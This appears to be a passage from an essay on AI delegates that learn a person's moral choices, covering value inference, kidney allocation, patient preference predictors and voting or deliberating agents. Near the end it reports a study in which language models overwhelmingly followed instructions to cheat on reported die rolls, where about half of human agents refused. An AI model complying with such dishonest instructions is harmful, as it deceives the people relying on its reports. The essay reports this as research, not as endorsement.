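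- The principal really values a dependent at 0.10, but the thought of children adds another 0.50 that the principal would disown on reflection.
- The principal's true values are the exact opposite of the fitted weights, and the principal reliably acts against them.

| Account | A − B by the principal's values | Added by systematic error | A − B in the choices | P(A) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random slips only | −0.9 | 0 | −0.9 | 0.29 |
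| Swayed by dependents | +0.1 | −1.0 | −0.9 | 0.29 |
| Acts against own values | +0.9 | −1.8 | −0.9 | 0.29 |

The three accounts give the same probability for every possible pair, so no further comparisons would distinguish them. But by the principal's own values, this kidney should go to B on the first account and to A on the other two.

The third account is absurd, but Armstrong and Mindermann show that we also can't rule it out for being needlessly complicated. They measure the complexity of an account by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Adding little more than two minus signs to a program for the sensible account, one on the values and one on the planner, turns it into a program for the opposite account. Some silly accounts are even simpler than the sensible one. For example, the person might value nothing and just behave as they do, or value exactly whatever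 they do and never make a mistake. Either account needs little more than a description of the behaviour, whereas a sensible account also has to specify which parts of the behaviour are errors. This part of the argument is not a strict proof, because the length of a program depends on the programming language, and Armstrong and Mindermann have to assume a reasonable one.

Extra assumptions can decide between the accounts. If people mostly act in line with their values, the third account is wrong. If their errors are also random, and rarer when more is at stake, the first account is right. Designers make these assumptions whenever they read the weights of a logistic choice model as the principal's values. If the errors are systematic, designers will mistake a recurring bias for a value.

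A designer who suspects the second account could instead assume that people's calm judgements are closer to their values than their heated ones are, and repeat the questions a day later with the children described in less emotional language. If the weight on dependents fell to 0.10, that would support the second account.

Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions "normative" because observation alone can't establish them, and they connect the result to David Hume's argument that we can't derive what ought to be from what is alone. Asking the principal doesn't avoid the problem entirely. An answer such as "I got carried away by the children" is also behaviour, and it is evidence about the principal's values only if we assume that the principal is sincere and has some insight into them.

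The result is less damaging than it sounds. People make these assumptions about each other every day and, as Armstrong and Mindermann point out, often agree about when someone is being irrational. A designer can write the assumptions down and ask the principal to approve them. A delegate that only copies choices doesn't need them until conditions change, since before then all three accounts lead to the same copy. If the principal trained the delegate on moving descriptions of families and the hospital sends a table of numbers, the second account suggests that dependents should now count for less. A designer who wants the delegate to avoid the principal's mistakes needs the assumptions from the start.

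### Repeating the past

People can be argued out of a moral judgement. If a principal favours a parent over a childless patient, a friend might ask whether the childless patient's life is worth less. The principal may have an answer, or may start to choose differently, but the delegate's weights will stay as they were after training.

Vierhout's master's thesis, *The Possibility of Normative Moral Decision Making Artificial Intelligence* (2024), develops this worry for BAIT, the system that predicts how a doctor's colleagues would decide. It considers using BAIT for rare, grave decisions, such as whether to operate on a premature baby who may die. Vierhout sees little harm in following past decisions for a common injury like a torn meniscus, but rare cases supply less data, and doctors have more to learn from each one. Vierhout thinks moral insight often comes when someone facing a particular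 patient departs from what they would have said in general and sees what happens. BAIT learns from doctors' judgements of invented cases, so it captures only what they would say in general.

Doctors may also find it hard to disagree with the system. Vierhout compares them to an experienced firefighter who leaves a building because he knows it will collapse, but can't say how he knows. A doctor who overrules the predicted advice of a panel of experts on a similar intuition will have trouble defending the decision if the child dies, especially in court. A decision that matches the panel's figures is much easier to defend, so even a doctor who understands the system's limits may drift towards its answers. This argument is philosophical, and Vierhout did not observe any doctors using the system, but the pressure it describes is plausible.

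Vierhout also gives the best reply, which is that a record of past choices can help people revise their judgements. If the fitted weights showed that a patient's skin colour affected decisions, most doctors would be appalled and would try to change. Students could use the weights to learn how experts think, and doctors in the Netherlands could compare theirs with those of doctors in India. But Vierhout warns that after several rounds of such corrections, the weights may show the reasons doctors would like to have rather than the ones that influence their decisions.

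Developers can also retrain a model when people's views change, but they need to keep old answers from outweighing new ones. Suppose a principal gave 600 answers consistent with a weight of 0.60 per dependent, then decided that dependents shouldn't count and gave 60 more. A model that treated all 660 answers equally would still estimate the weight at roughly 0.55.

The new answers also have to come from the principal, since retraining on the delegate's own decisions would confirm the old weights. A principal who wants the delegate to keep up with their views should keep deciding some cases themselves, before seeing its prediction.

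### When the people who train a model are wrong

A principal's settled and up-to-date judgement can still be wrong. Delphi, the best-known attempt to train a model on moral judgements, shows how a model can inherit such errors. *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) describes Delphi as a language model trained on 1.7 million judgements of everyday situations. These came from crowdworkers, mostly educated white Americans, so Delphi pools many people's judgements and is not anyone's personal delegate.

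The model starts from an 11-billion-parameter network already trained to answer common-sense questions, because seeing what is wrong with asking a child to poke a coin into a socket requires some knowledge of the world. It reads a description and returns a short verdict. It rates killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save a child as okay, and killing a bear to please a child as wrong.

Delphi matched the crowdworkers' verdicts on 92.8% of cases it had not seen. Without examples, GPT-4 matched 79.5% and GPT-3 matched 60.2%, though GPT-3 reached 82.8% when it was given some examples first. Those models are now old, and newer ones may do better. Delphi reached 86.9% when trained on only 0.1% of the training data.

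Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that Delphi knows little about cultures outside its training data and reproduces common social prejudices. More training on the same judgements wouldn't remove these prejudices, because a model that copies a shared prejudice is marked correct on the test. They released the judgements without endorsing them, and they compare their method with two ideas from the philosopher John Rawls. In 1951 Rawls suggested looking for the patterns in many people's judgements of particular cases. He later argued that principles and judgements should each be used to correct the other, a process he called reflective equilibrium. Delphi itself only looks for patterns in judgements.

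In *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment*, Schuster and Kilov (2025) ask why anyone who disagrees with such a model should defer to it. One possible reason is the wisdom of crowds. According to Condorcet's jury theorem, if each voter is independently more likely than not to be right, a majority is more likely to be right than a single voter. With 101 voters who are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time. But if each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 2% of the time. Pooling many judgements therefore removes scattered mistakes but reinforces shared ones, whether the judgements come from many voters or from one person's 600 answers.

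For many tasks, developers can check which of these situations they are in. In Schuster and Kilov's example, a face recognition system trained on clear pictures of Barack Obama may recognise him in a blurred one, but it will fail on the former Australian prime minister Kevin Rudd if nobody who labelled the pictures knew his face. Testers can discover this with pictures of people whose identity they already know. For controversial moral questions, they have no known answers to test against. A society that worships youth may be wrong to put young lives before old ones, and a model trained on its judgements would then be wrong in the same way, but nobody could prove it.

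Schuster and Kilov also consider whether people could accept the model's answers as they accept the result of an election they lost. Suppose the public is divided over whether past substance abuse should affect someone's place on an organ waiting list. In a referendum, people can debate the policy and know what they are voting for. If they only judge invented transplant cases, nobody knows what policy a model will extract from their answers, so the losing side has less reason to accept it.

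A fair defence of these models is that human doctors and committees can't check their moral judgements against known right answers either, and that few builders claim to have found moral truth. The claim for a personal delegate is even more modest, since it is only supposed to represent one person. This defence is good when the decision concerns the principal's own life, but weaker when the delegate helps allocate kidneys, because a patient has little reason to care about the preferences somebody else's delegate has learned.

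### Moral choices inside the method

Baum and Slavkovik (2025) argue in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* that a designer cannot stay neutral by leaving all the moral questions to the people who supply the data, because this only makes the remaining moral choices less visible. Someone still has to decide whose judgements count, how to measure and weigh them, and how to combine them.

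They illustrate this with the famous photograph of a naked girl fleeing a napalm attack in Vietnam, which a moderation system has to remove or leave up. In their simplified scoring, leaving it up has two points in its favour (the picture is historically important and in the public domain) and one against it (it shows a naked child). Removing it has one point in its favour and one against. If an acceptable option needs at least two favourable points, the system must leave the picture up. If one unfavourable point rules an option out, neither option is acceptable. The evaluations are the same in both cases, so the outcome depends on the designer's rule.

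A delegate trained by one person also contains choices made by its designer. For example, a weighted sum leaves out absolute rules unless the designer adds them. If the person thinks that some facts should settle the matter whatever else is true, training will find the weights that fit most closely, and the output won't show that the model lets other facts outweigh the rule.

Baum and Slavkovik do accept personal models for some decisions. Someone who objects to nudity may want their own phone to block such pictures, and it would be wrong to impose the average user's standard on them. They trace this to Sen's idea that some decisions belong to the individual.

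### What the person would judge if informed and unbiased

One response to all these problems is to model an improved version of the principal. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg (2021) propose this for kidney allocation in *How AI Can Aid Bioethics*. They describe a transplant surgeon who was woken at 3 a.m. and had a few minutes to decide which patient would get a kidney. He was groggy, had no time to read the charts, and presumably liked some patients more than others. A model that copied such decisions would copy the effects of tiredness and favouritism. They would rather predict what he would decide if informed, rational and impartial. They take this idea from a philosophical tradition in which the right answer is the one an ideal observer would give.

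They begin by asking people which facts about patients should affect the decision and which should not. They then fit a model to each participant's choices in the usual way. The unusual part is what comes next, when the researchers correct the model for three kinds of error:

- **Ignorance:** They give participants different amounts of information and measure how their choices change. The model can then predict what someone who knew little would have chosen with full information.
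- **Confusion:** They vary how many facts participants see about each patient, from three to nine. If someone gives a fact great weight only when there are nine to read, the weight may come from being overwhelmed.
- **Bias:** They leave out facts that nearly everyone calls irrelevant, such as race and religion, and check whether other facts, such as postcodes, bring them back indirectly.

The first correction has a precedent. The American judge Thurgood Marshall argued in the 1970s that the public would reject the death penalty if it knew more about it, and Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg cite a 1976 study as confirming this. The researchers could similarly tell the principal who marks down drinkers what caused each patient's illness. If the principal then stops marking down drinkers whose disease is inherited, the corrected delegate should do the same.

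The surgeon would still make the decision. He could be more confident if the model's answer matched his own, and if it didn't, he would have a reason to stop and think, or to call the ethics committee if there was time. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg claim only that the model's answer would be useful evidence, not that it would reveal what is "really and truly" moral.

But someone has to define the ideal. In the surveys that Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg describe, people largely agreed that race, gender and wealth should not matter, but they were divided about dependents. If favouring parents is a bias, the corrected model should ignore dependents, which puts patient A ahead by 0.3; otherwise, B stays ahead by 0.9. Someone else might call counting life-years a bias against older people, and without life-years B's lead grows to 1.6. So who gets the kidney can depend on the definition of bias,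 which the principal's past choices don't provide.

The other corrections raise similar questions. The effect of giving the principal more information may depend on which information they get. An hour of reading about children who lost a parent and an hour about discrimination against childless people would probably push them in opposite directions. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg admit that it may be hard to tell confusion from a sensible response to context, since a fact can rightly matter more when other facts are present.

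They answer that people already criticise each other for being ignorant, confused or biased, so the model would only hold them to their own standards. This is convincing where the principal accepts a particular correction after seeing what it does. It relies on the assumption from the second account above, that a person's calm and informed judgements are closer to their values. A principal can accept that assumption in general and still reject how a designer applies it. The safest corrected delegate would therefore show both the answer that follows the principal's record and the corrected one, and explain which change made them differ.

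Accuracy is also harder to test, because nobody has a set of held-out choices made by a fully informed and unbiased version of the principal. Researchers can test one correction at a time. For example, they can predict how people will choose after learning the cause of a disease, then tell them the cause and see what they choose. But they can only guess what the principal would choose if fully informed and unbiased.

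### Following views or serving interests

Political theorists have a related debate about whether elected representatives should be "delegates", who vote as their constituents wish, or "trustees", who vote for what they think is best for their constituents. In *From Delegates to Trustees*, Fulay, Zhu and Bakker (2026) applied this distinction to language models. They simulated votes on American policy issues, with some models reproducing people's expressed preferences and others weighing people's short-term and long-term interests.

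When the trustee-style models gave more weight to long-term interests, their votes were closer to expert consensus on issues that experts understand well. On issues without clear agreement, their votes moved towards the language model's default opinions. Fulay and colleagues conclude that copying people's views protects their autonomy but can lead to policies that experts think are bad for them, while the trustee approach risks paternalism and bias.

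As a rough rule, this suggests that a trustee can improve on a principal's choice when the choice depends on a factual mistake and the evidence is clear. But there is no consensus on questions such as whether dependents should count. A trustee asked to decide one would probably replace the principal's opinion with the model's, and the principal might not notice.

### Predicting the wishes of a patient who can't be asked

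Most of these problems would be easier to solve if the designer could keep consulting the principal, but one proposed use is for patients who have lost the capacity to decide about their own treatment. Doctors usually ask a relative to choose as the patient would have chosen. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, by Brian Earp and colleagues, opens with the case of S, a 26-year-old woman whom a cardiac arrest had left in a vegetative state. She had given no instructions, and her husband and parents disagreed about whether she would have wanted doctors to keep her alive.

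When it is medically unclear which treatment is better, relatives guess the patient's wishes correctly only slightly more often than chance, according to studies that Earp's team cites. Many relatives also find the responsibility distressing, and few people write down their wishes in advance. Annette Rid and David Wendler had therefore proposed a patient preference predictor, which would use a survey of many people about hypothetical treatments to predict a patient's wishes from facts such as age and gender. The personalised version would be a language model fine-tuned on the patient's own material, such as medical records, emails, earlier treatment decisions or answers to a choice experiment.

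*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) reports a first working test, using data from 1,811 people in Switzerland. Three models predicted whether a person would want resuscitation if their heart stopped. One used only demographic facts, another used information likely to be in medical records, and a third used more about the person's preferences. The best was right 70.6% of the time on average, and all three were more accurate than the people's own partners. That is a strong practical argument for such tools, but because even the demographic model beat the partners, the advantage didn't depend on detailed information about the individual.

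Critics of the original predictor objected that it used the wrong kind of evidence. Stephen John and Nathaniel Sharadin argued that respecting someone's autonomy means deciding for reasons that person would have recognised. Few people would say they want to be kept alive because most women their age do. The personalised version partly answers this objection, since it learns from what the patient wrote and did. A stricter form of the objection is that no machine can appreciate a person's reasons, however personal its data.

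Earp and his co-authors reply that nobody demands that relatives explain a patient's preferences. If a daughter remembers her father saying that he never wanted to be on a ventilator, doctors will take her word for it even if she has no idea why he felt that way. Patients often can't explain their own preferences either. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026), a later reply to critics, adds that a language model could point to evidence for people to assess, such as an email in which a man wrote, after a friend's father had a stroke, that he would never want to live like that. Knowing what someone wanted does seem useful even without the reasons, although the reasons would help to decide whether an old remark applies to a new situation.

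Another objection, from Jakob Mainz, is that people may care about how a prediction is made as well as about the result. Someone might hate the idea of a computer reading their messages to decide whether they live. The proposal would address this by making the predictor voluntary and letting people choose which data it uses. That works for those who were asked in time. For the rest, the original proposal lists several options, from asking the family's permission to not using the predictor at all. It doesn't recommend one, except to say that hospitals should follow existing law at first.

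Critics also doubt that the data represent the person accurately, since people present a flattering version of themselves online. Earp and colleagues suggest using interviews and questionnaires instead, and point out that people also feel pressure to sound devout or devoted to their families when they plan their care with a doctor. *Patient preference predictors revisited* objects that predictors tend to ignore the setting, the timing and the patient's relationships. A wish someone expressed at home in good health may not hold in their third week of intensive care.

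Relatives, like the doctors in Vierhout's argument, might find it hard to contradict a computer. Earp and colleagues want the family and the medical team to remain responsible and to treat the prediction as one piece of evidence. They also report a reviewer's worry that even an optional tool would make families feel obliged to use it, and they agree this could happen. They recommend starting with small, closely watched trials.

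The hardest question is what the predictor should predict. The developers of a resuscitation tool, in an account published by BMJ, say they faced this question as soon as they began. They could train the tool to predict the instructions in a patient's file, what the patient would have wanted, what patient and doctor would have agreed after discussion, or whether doctors would attempt resuscitation. These can differ, so a model could predict any one of them well and get the others wrong.

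The philosopher Ben Schwan similarly asked Earp and colleagues whether the tool should predict the choice a patient would actually make or the choice that fits the patient's values. They chose the latter, and gave the example of a patient so morbidly afraid of needles that he could never bring himself to accept an injection. Once he is unconscious, they say, doctors shouldn't withhold intravenous drugs just because he would have refused them.

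Most people would probably agree about the needles. But to reach that answer, the predictor has to treat the fear as an error and the wish to live as a value. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that no record of choices can justify this step by itself. Other cases are less clear. A patient who refuses a blood transfusion on religious grounds may be acting on his deepest commitment, while a doctor who doesn't share his religion might attribute the refusal to irrational fear.

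The usual test of such a predictor makes this worse. Earp and colleagues propose to check it by asking healthy people about hypothetical treatments and comparing their answers with the predictions. If the man with the fear of needles took part, he would refuse the injection. The test would then score a predictor that copied his choices as right and the one Earp and colleagues want as wrong. To test for values, researchers would have to ask people, while they could still answer, which of their own refusals they would want a doctor to overrule.

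## Letting the delegate decide, vote and deliberate

When a hospital or a committee acts on a delegate's output, the delegate's mistakes affect other people, whereas a wrong prediction in a survey harms nobody. The principal may also behave differently, knowing that the delegate's answers have consequences.

### Which decisions to hand over

A delegate can have more or less authority. It can suggest an answer, prepare a decision that takes effect unless the principal objects in time, or act alone and report afterwards. In *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents*, Fell (2026) asked 12 people in Britain about AI agents that would manage their home energy. At first they all wanted an agent that gave advice and acted only with explicit permission, though some could imagine giving it more independence once they trusted it.

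The same order makes sense for a delegate trained on choices. It can begin by predicting each decision without showing the prediction to the principal, who still decides every case. After a few hundred cases, the principal can check which kinds of decision the delegate predicts correctly and hand over those first. How easily someone can undo a mistake matters as much as accuracy. If a food-rescue delegate sends bread to the wrong charity, the staff can make up for it the next day. Surgeons can't take back a transplanted kidney, so a delegate that helps allocate kidneys should only advise.

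### When to refer a case back

A delegate with some authority needs a rule for when to consult its principal. Suppose a wrong decision does five times as much harm as the trouble of consulting. Consulting is worthwhile whenever the chance of a mistake is above one in five, so the delegate should decide only if it gives one option a probability of at least 0.80. In the logistic model, this requires a score difference of at least 1.39. Patient B leads patient A by only 0.9, so the delegate would refer that case to the principal. If a mistake were fifty times as harmful as consulting, the required probability would be 0.98, and the delegate would refer so many cases that it would save little work.

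The designer can use the test results to estimate the effect of referral. The delegate in the section on testing got 153 of 180 questions right. Suppose it was right on 111 of the 120 questions it was most confident about, and on 42 of the other 60. Referring those 60 to the principal would halve the error rate on the questions the delegate decides, from 15% to 7.5%, but the principal would have to answer a third of all the questions.

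The delegate's probabilities are unreliable for cases unlike those in the test. If the survey covered differences of up to 20 life-years and a real patient would gain 40 more than the other, a weighted sum will give a very high probability of choosing that patient, because the score keeps rising with the difference. The delegate should therefore refer any case with a value outside the surveyed range or with a criterion missing. It can't detect a relevant fact that it has no input for, such as that one of the patients is the donor's sister, so somebody who knows the whole case must also be able to refer it.

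Language-model agents often have to judge whether they know enough to speak for a user. On Habermolt, the public platform where agents deliberate for absent users, an agent looks through the open debates and joins those where it judges its notes on the user to be sufficient. Low and Duys write in *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives* that such agents still need to learn to tell when they have a real basis to speak for someone and when they are guessing.

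### Checking, correcting and retraining

If the delegate refers only close calls to the principal, nobody will notice when it is confident and wrong. It should also send the principal a random share of its cases, perhaps one in ten, without showing its prediction.

These blind cases can also show when to retrain the delegate, which is more useful than retraining on a fixed schedule. Suppose the delegate normally matches the principal 85% of the time, and the principal reviews the results after every 60 blind cases. If 46 or fewer matches is the threshold for action, a review will give a false alarm about 6% of the time when the match rate is still 85%, and will catch a fall to 70% about 90% of the time. If one case in ten is blind, collecting 60 takes 600 decisions, so a delegate that handles few cases should send back a larger share. The principal should look at the mismatches before anyone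 retrains the model, since the match rate would also fall if the principal were tired or careless.

Habermolt's users rarely correct their agents, although they can edit an agent's notes, opinions and rankings at any time. A weekly email also shows each user the action that a language model rates as most likely to misrepresent them. Low and colleagues report that only 8 of the 91 people who had submitted opinions through agents hosted on the platform had ever revised one. Some of the others may have been satisfied, but Low and Duys suspect that people don't bother to check an agent when the outcome won't change anything for them.

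When users did correct their agents, the platform couldn't distinguish an agent's mistake from a user's change of mind. Correcting the notes affected what the agent wrote later but didn't change the opinions it had already given in other debates. So the more an agent had done for its user, the more old opinions the user would have to find and fix.

A weighted sum is easier to correct than a neural network. If a principal sets the weight on dependents to zero, a computer can rerun every past decision and list the ones that would change. The list would include the choice between patients A and B, because A would now lead by 0.3. A neural network has no single weight for dependents, so the principal has to correct it with new answers. A list of past mistakes comes too late for the patients involved, so the principal should go through a set of invented cases in the same way before the delegate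 has any influence.

### One model per voter, then an average

Kidney allocation affects many people, which is a reason to let many people's models decide together. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, built an influential early system of this kind from the Moral Machine's driverless-car dilemmas, using about 18.3 million choices from 1.3 million people, or roughly 14 each. They fitted a weighted sum to each person's choices and averaged the weights across everyone. The system then chose the option that scored highest under the averaged weights. They meant it to decide only when engineering and the law had failed to settle what the car should do.

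Noothigattu and colleagues averaged the weights mainly for speed, because a car about to crash has no time to run 1.3 million models. They also proved that, after this averaging, the option with the highest score is a winner under all the common voting rules, so the designer doesn't have to choose one.

The averaged model picked the same option as a vote among the individual models in 98.2% of cases with two options and 95.1% with ten. Averaging therefore loses little compared with polling the models, but these figures don't show whether the models represent the people. The researchers couldn't test that on the real data, because nobody knows how 1.3 million people would have voted on a new dilemma. In simulations where they knew each voter's true weights, models fitted to 30 choices per voter found the right group winner 84.3% of the time, and models fitted to 100 choices did so 92.4% of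 the time. The researchers acknowledge that 14 choices per person may be too few for accurate individual models, but they expect much of the noise to cancel out in the average.

Averaging people's raw weights gives more influence to those who choose more consistently. As the first section explained, when two people make the same trade-offs, the one who follows them more consistently has larger weights, and someone whose weights are twice as large has twice the effect on the average. The designer can prevent this by rescaling everyone's weights to the same overall size.

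### What averaging does to a minority

Even with rescaled weights, a minority can get less than its share. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (Feffer, Heidari and Lipton, 2023) shows this for a population of two groups, with full agreement within each group.

Suppose 70 of 100 people care only about life-years and 30 care only about dependents, with both criteria on comparable scales. The averaged weights are 0.7 for life-years and 0.3 for dependents. The groups disagree whenever one patient would gain more life-years and the other has more dependents. The averaged weights favour the minority's choice only if the difference in dependents is more than 2.33 times the difference in life-years (0.7 divided by 0.3). If differences in every direction are equally likely, as Feffer and colleagues assume, the minority gets its choice in 26% of disputes, although it makes up 30% of the population.

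The shortfall grows as the groups become more opposed. Each group's weights can be drawn as an arrow, and the angle between the arrows shows how far apart the groups are. The formula used by Feffer and colleagues gives these results for a minority of 30%:

| Angle between the groups' weights | Disputes the minority wins |
|---|---|
| 60° | 28% |
| 90° (the example above) | 26% |
| 120° | 21% |
| 150° | 13% |
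| 180° (exact opposites) | 0% |

Getting 26% instead of 30% is a modest loss. A separate majority vote on each pair of patients would be worse for the minority, because the 70 would win every time. The objection is more serious when the groups are strongly opposed or when people learn to manipulate the average.

In the example, the majority could report a weight of 0.90 for life-years and −0.43 for dependents, as though having dependents counted against a patient. The two groups' weights on dependents would then cancel out, and life-years would decide every case. The minority couldn't gain by misreporting its own weights. Feffer and colleagues prove that whenever this contest reaches an equilibrium, the majority wins every dispute. It may never reach one if the groups are almost equal in size and hold nearly opposite views. Feffer and colleagues assume that people report their weights directly.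 Manipulating a delegate trained on choices takes more work, but a principal could do it by picking the childless patient in every close pair.

Other ways of combining the models also have problems. If the designer uses the median of each weight, no individual can gain by lying, but the majority in the example wins every dispute even when everyone is honest. If the designer instead draws one person's model at random for each decision, the minority wins 30% of disputes on average and no one has a reason to lie. But when the models disagree, which patient gets the kidney depends on whose model happens to be drawn.

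### Voting for absent members

A group that makes many decisions can also share out the wins over time. *Perpetual voting* rules do this by taking account of who has won before, but they work badly when members miss meetings. *Artificial Delegates Resolve Fairness Issues in Perpetual Voting with Partial Turnout* (Shah, Abels and colleagues, 2025) tested whether delegates trained on members' past votes could vote in place of absent members.

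One such rule, Perpetual Consensus, gives more say to people who have been losing, but it also gives people who miss meetings too much influence over the next decision they attend. Every voter starts with a weight of 1 and gains 1 in each round. The voters who approved the winning option then lose a combined weight equal to the total number of voters, split equally among them. If 10 of 20 voters approved the winner, each of them loses 2 and ends the round 1 lower, while the others end it 1 higher. The rule treats someone who misses five meetings as having lost five times, so that person returns with a weight of 6.

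Shah and colleagues simulated groups of 20 voters, 14 in a majority and 6 in a minority, who chose among five options in each of 50 rounds. A delegate learned a member's weights from the options that member had approved when present. It voted only on that member's behalf, and only when the member was absent.

Absences generally led to longer losing streaks for some voters, and under most of the rules they made influence less equal. When delegates voted for absent members, the fairness measures were typically not significantly different from those with full attendance. The measures stayed fairly stable until members were absent more than half the time, when the delegates had too few votes to learn from. Even with delegates, voters' wins matched their fair share slightly less closely than with full attendance under two of the four rules. Under ordinary approval voting, absences could make the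 results fairer, probably because the minority sometimes won when many of the majority were away.

The simulation made the delegates' task easier. Its voters followed weighted sums with little noise, the kind of rule the delegates were fitting, and the voters' preferences never changed. Voters were also absent at random, whereas real members may stay away because they dislike the options or have given up on the group. Their past votes may then be a poor guide to what they want.

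Other studies use similar voting rules or models but let whole countries vote. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) fits one model to each country's Moral Machine answers and lets the models vote on 100 decisions in a row. Shah and colleagues describe the outcomes as more representative than those of a single global model. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) also treats each country as a voter, with 24 learned weights. Giving each country a vote protects small countries, but minorities within a country get no separate vote. The 2023 paper warns that its results don't show that such models are ready to automate moral reasoning.

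### Language models that deliberate for people

An agent that votes on someone's behalf only has to choose among the options on offer. An agent that deliberates also has to argue, respond to other people's arguments and accept or refuse compromises.

On Habermolt, each agent interviews its user, keeps notes and writes an opinion for each debate. It may also propose a statement for the whole group to adopt. Every agent ranks the proposed statements, and a voting rule that compares them in pairs picks the winner. By May 2026, the platform had 140 debates, 159 agents and 2,404 opinions.

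To check representation indirectly, Low and colleagues measured how similar the opinions in each debate were to one another, on a scale where 1 means practically the same. Opinions that agents wrote from their notes alone scored 0.745. Those written after an interview about the topic scored 0.649, though there were only 33 of them. In one debate, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same four words. Agents with longer notes didn't write more distinctive opinions, so the language model's usual way of answering may have been replacing the information it had about the user.

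The interview can also influence the user's opinion. Low and Duys give the example of a proposed social media ban for children under 15. A parent who is asked about children's mental health online leans towards the ban, but leans against it when asked whether the state should decide what teenagers do online.

The winning statements tended to be vague. Two language models compared ten ways of producing a group statement and rated Habermolt's own method the most representative, but they gave its statements only 2.2 and 1.5 out of 5 for being specific enough to act on. Statements from a single language model told to be specific scored 3.9 and 2.9 but were less representative on average.

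Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, reported a trial that asked people directly how they felt about their agents. The 746 American participants divided budgets among priorities in AI policy, such as requiring consent for the use of personal data. Each person took part in three procedures, in random order and on different topics:

| Procedure | Average satisfaction (out of 10) |
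|---|---|
| The person joins a discussion with four AI agents | 7.6 |
| An agent interviews the person, then joins the discussion in their place | 6.9 |
| One AI interviews the person and writes the budget alone | 6.1 |

People considered the first two procedures about equally fair. They generally agreed that their agent had represented their opinions accurately and hadn't said things they wouldn't say. But one person felt their agent "was steamrolled", and another felt they had no control over the discussion after the short interview. The other agents in the discussion represented invented people, so the trial doesn't show what happens when many real people send agents to argue with each other.

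In an earlier version, Anthis and colleagues had agents write general rules for large groups of AI agents, but every discussion ended at the earliest possible point because the agents already agreed. The researchers switched to budgets because more money for one priority means less for another.

They then ran thousands of simulated discussions to see what gives an agent influence. In one set, the group's budget was 75.0% similar to what a person wanted when an agent represented them and 68.8% similar when none did, a difference of about 6 percentage points. Telling the agent to write 100 words per message instead of 5 added about 3 points, as did making it very uncooperative instead of very cooperative. Speaking later in the round also helped. When agents ran on different companies' models, those using Claude Opus 5 had the most influence and those using Mistral Large the least. A person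 with a better model or a pushier prompt could therefore get more of what they want without having better arguments.

### What delegates trained on choices would do differently

Both of these systems rely mainly on what people say about their views. A delegate trained on kidney choices has almost the opposite strengths and weaknesses. It can rank any two patients described by its criteria, and its designer can check those rankings against choices that weren't used to train it. It has no speaking style that could win it extra influence. But it can't explain its ranking to another delegate or assess a proposal that its criteria don't cover, such as giving priority to registered organ donors. It can also be bland, as those systems can, because a hierarchical model fitted to few choices pulls its estimates of each person towards the average.

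The two kinds of delegate could work together. Suppose a group of language-model agents agrees that dependents should matter only when two patients are otherwise equal. A model trained on the principal's choices could apply that rule to a few hundred invented pairs of patients and count how often the principal would probably have chosen differently. If that happens often, the agent should consult the principal before accepting the compromise. Nobody seems to have tested this. It would work only for proposals that imply definite choices, and many of Habermolt's statements are too vague to do that.

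### How delegating changes the principal

The good ratings in the AI-policy trial may partly reflect misplaced trust. Fell examined this with the 12 participants in the home-energy study. They read a description of themselves that a language model had written from their survey answers, corrected it in an interview, and watched their agent respond to test questions. If the agent got a question badly wrong, the researcher updated the description and tried again.

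Afterwards, 10 of the 12 strongly agreed that their agent represented them well. But when the people and their agents separately answered a new set of questions, the match ranged from good to poor. The agents gave more uniform and more extreme answers than the people, and they never chose the neutral option. They matched people best on questions where most people agreed. Whenever a person and their agent took opposite sides on a proposal to slow electric car charging when there was little renewable power, the agent was the one in favour.

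Participants had mostly seen tests that ended in success, because the researcher kept adjusting the agent until it gave a suitable answer. They may also have become attached to something they had helped to make. Some preferred the agent's answer to their own and changed their minds. The study is small. People's views on unfamiliar energy schemes may also be unstable, so not every mismatch was an error by the agent. Designers can easily reduce this risk by showing principals how the delegate did on new questions, including the ones it got wrong.

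Telling people what a model has learned about them can also change their choices. *Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, a Duke University research poster by Chan, Doyle and colleagues, describes an experiment on kidney allocation. Participants answered 14 questions and then received a random assessment of their moral views. Those told by a supposed AI that they would care more about life expectancy then favoured patients with higher life expectancy in 20 kidney choices. The effects were stronger when the assessment supposedly came from expert psychologists. The poster gives no effect sizes, so the shift may have been small.

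Even a small shift in the principal's views could build up if the delegate keeps learning. A principal who sees that the delegate gives life-years the most weight may start to favour them, and the next round of training will then seem to confirm that weighting. The principal should therefore answer any retraining questions before seeing the current weights.

Delegating can also make people less honest. In the die-roll experiments from the first section, only about half of the people who chose a machine's training data picked the honest examples. The rest picked examples that sometimes inflated the roll or always reported a six. The results were similar in a second experiment, where people could report the rolls themselves instead and about half chose to delegate.

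Köbis and colleagues also compared human and machine agents that received written instructions. When the instructions asked for full cheating, about half of the human agents refused, even though complying paid better. The language models, which were from 2023 and 2024, overwhelmingly complied. Explicit warnings against cheating reduced their compliance but usually didn't eliminate it.

A delegate fitted to choices can't refuse. If its principal always favours patients from their own hospital, and the model receives the hospital as an input, it will learn to do the same even if nobody writes that rule down. But people sometimes behave better when they are training a machine. The players in the ultimatum game, described in the section on criteria, became fairer when they thought they were training an AI, although unlike the people in the die-roll experiments, they gave up money by doing so.

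### What people tell their own representative

In a group, the principal may also have a reason to mislead the delegate. *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (Chen, Huang and Luo, 2025) analyses the related decision of how much to tell the delegate. In its example, Alice and Bob are planning a weekend. On a scale from 0 (lively) to 100 (quiet), Alice wants 80 and Bob wants 30. Suppose each has an AI representative that assumes 50 until it learns more, and the plan is the average of the two representatives' positions.

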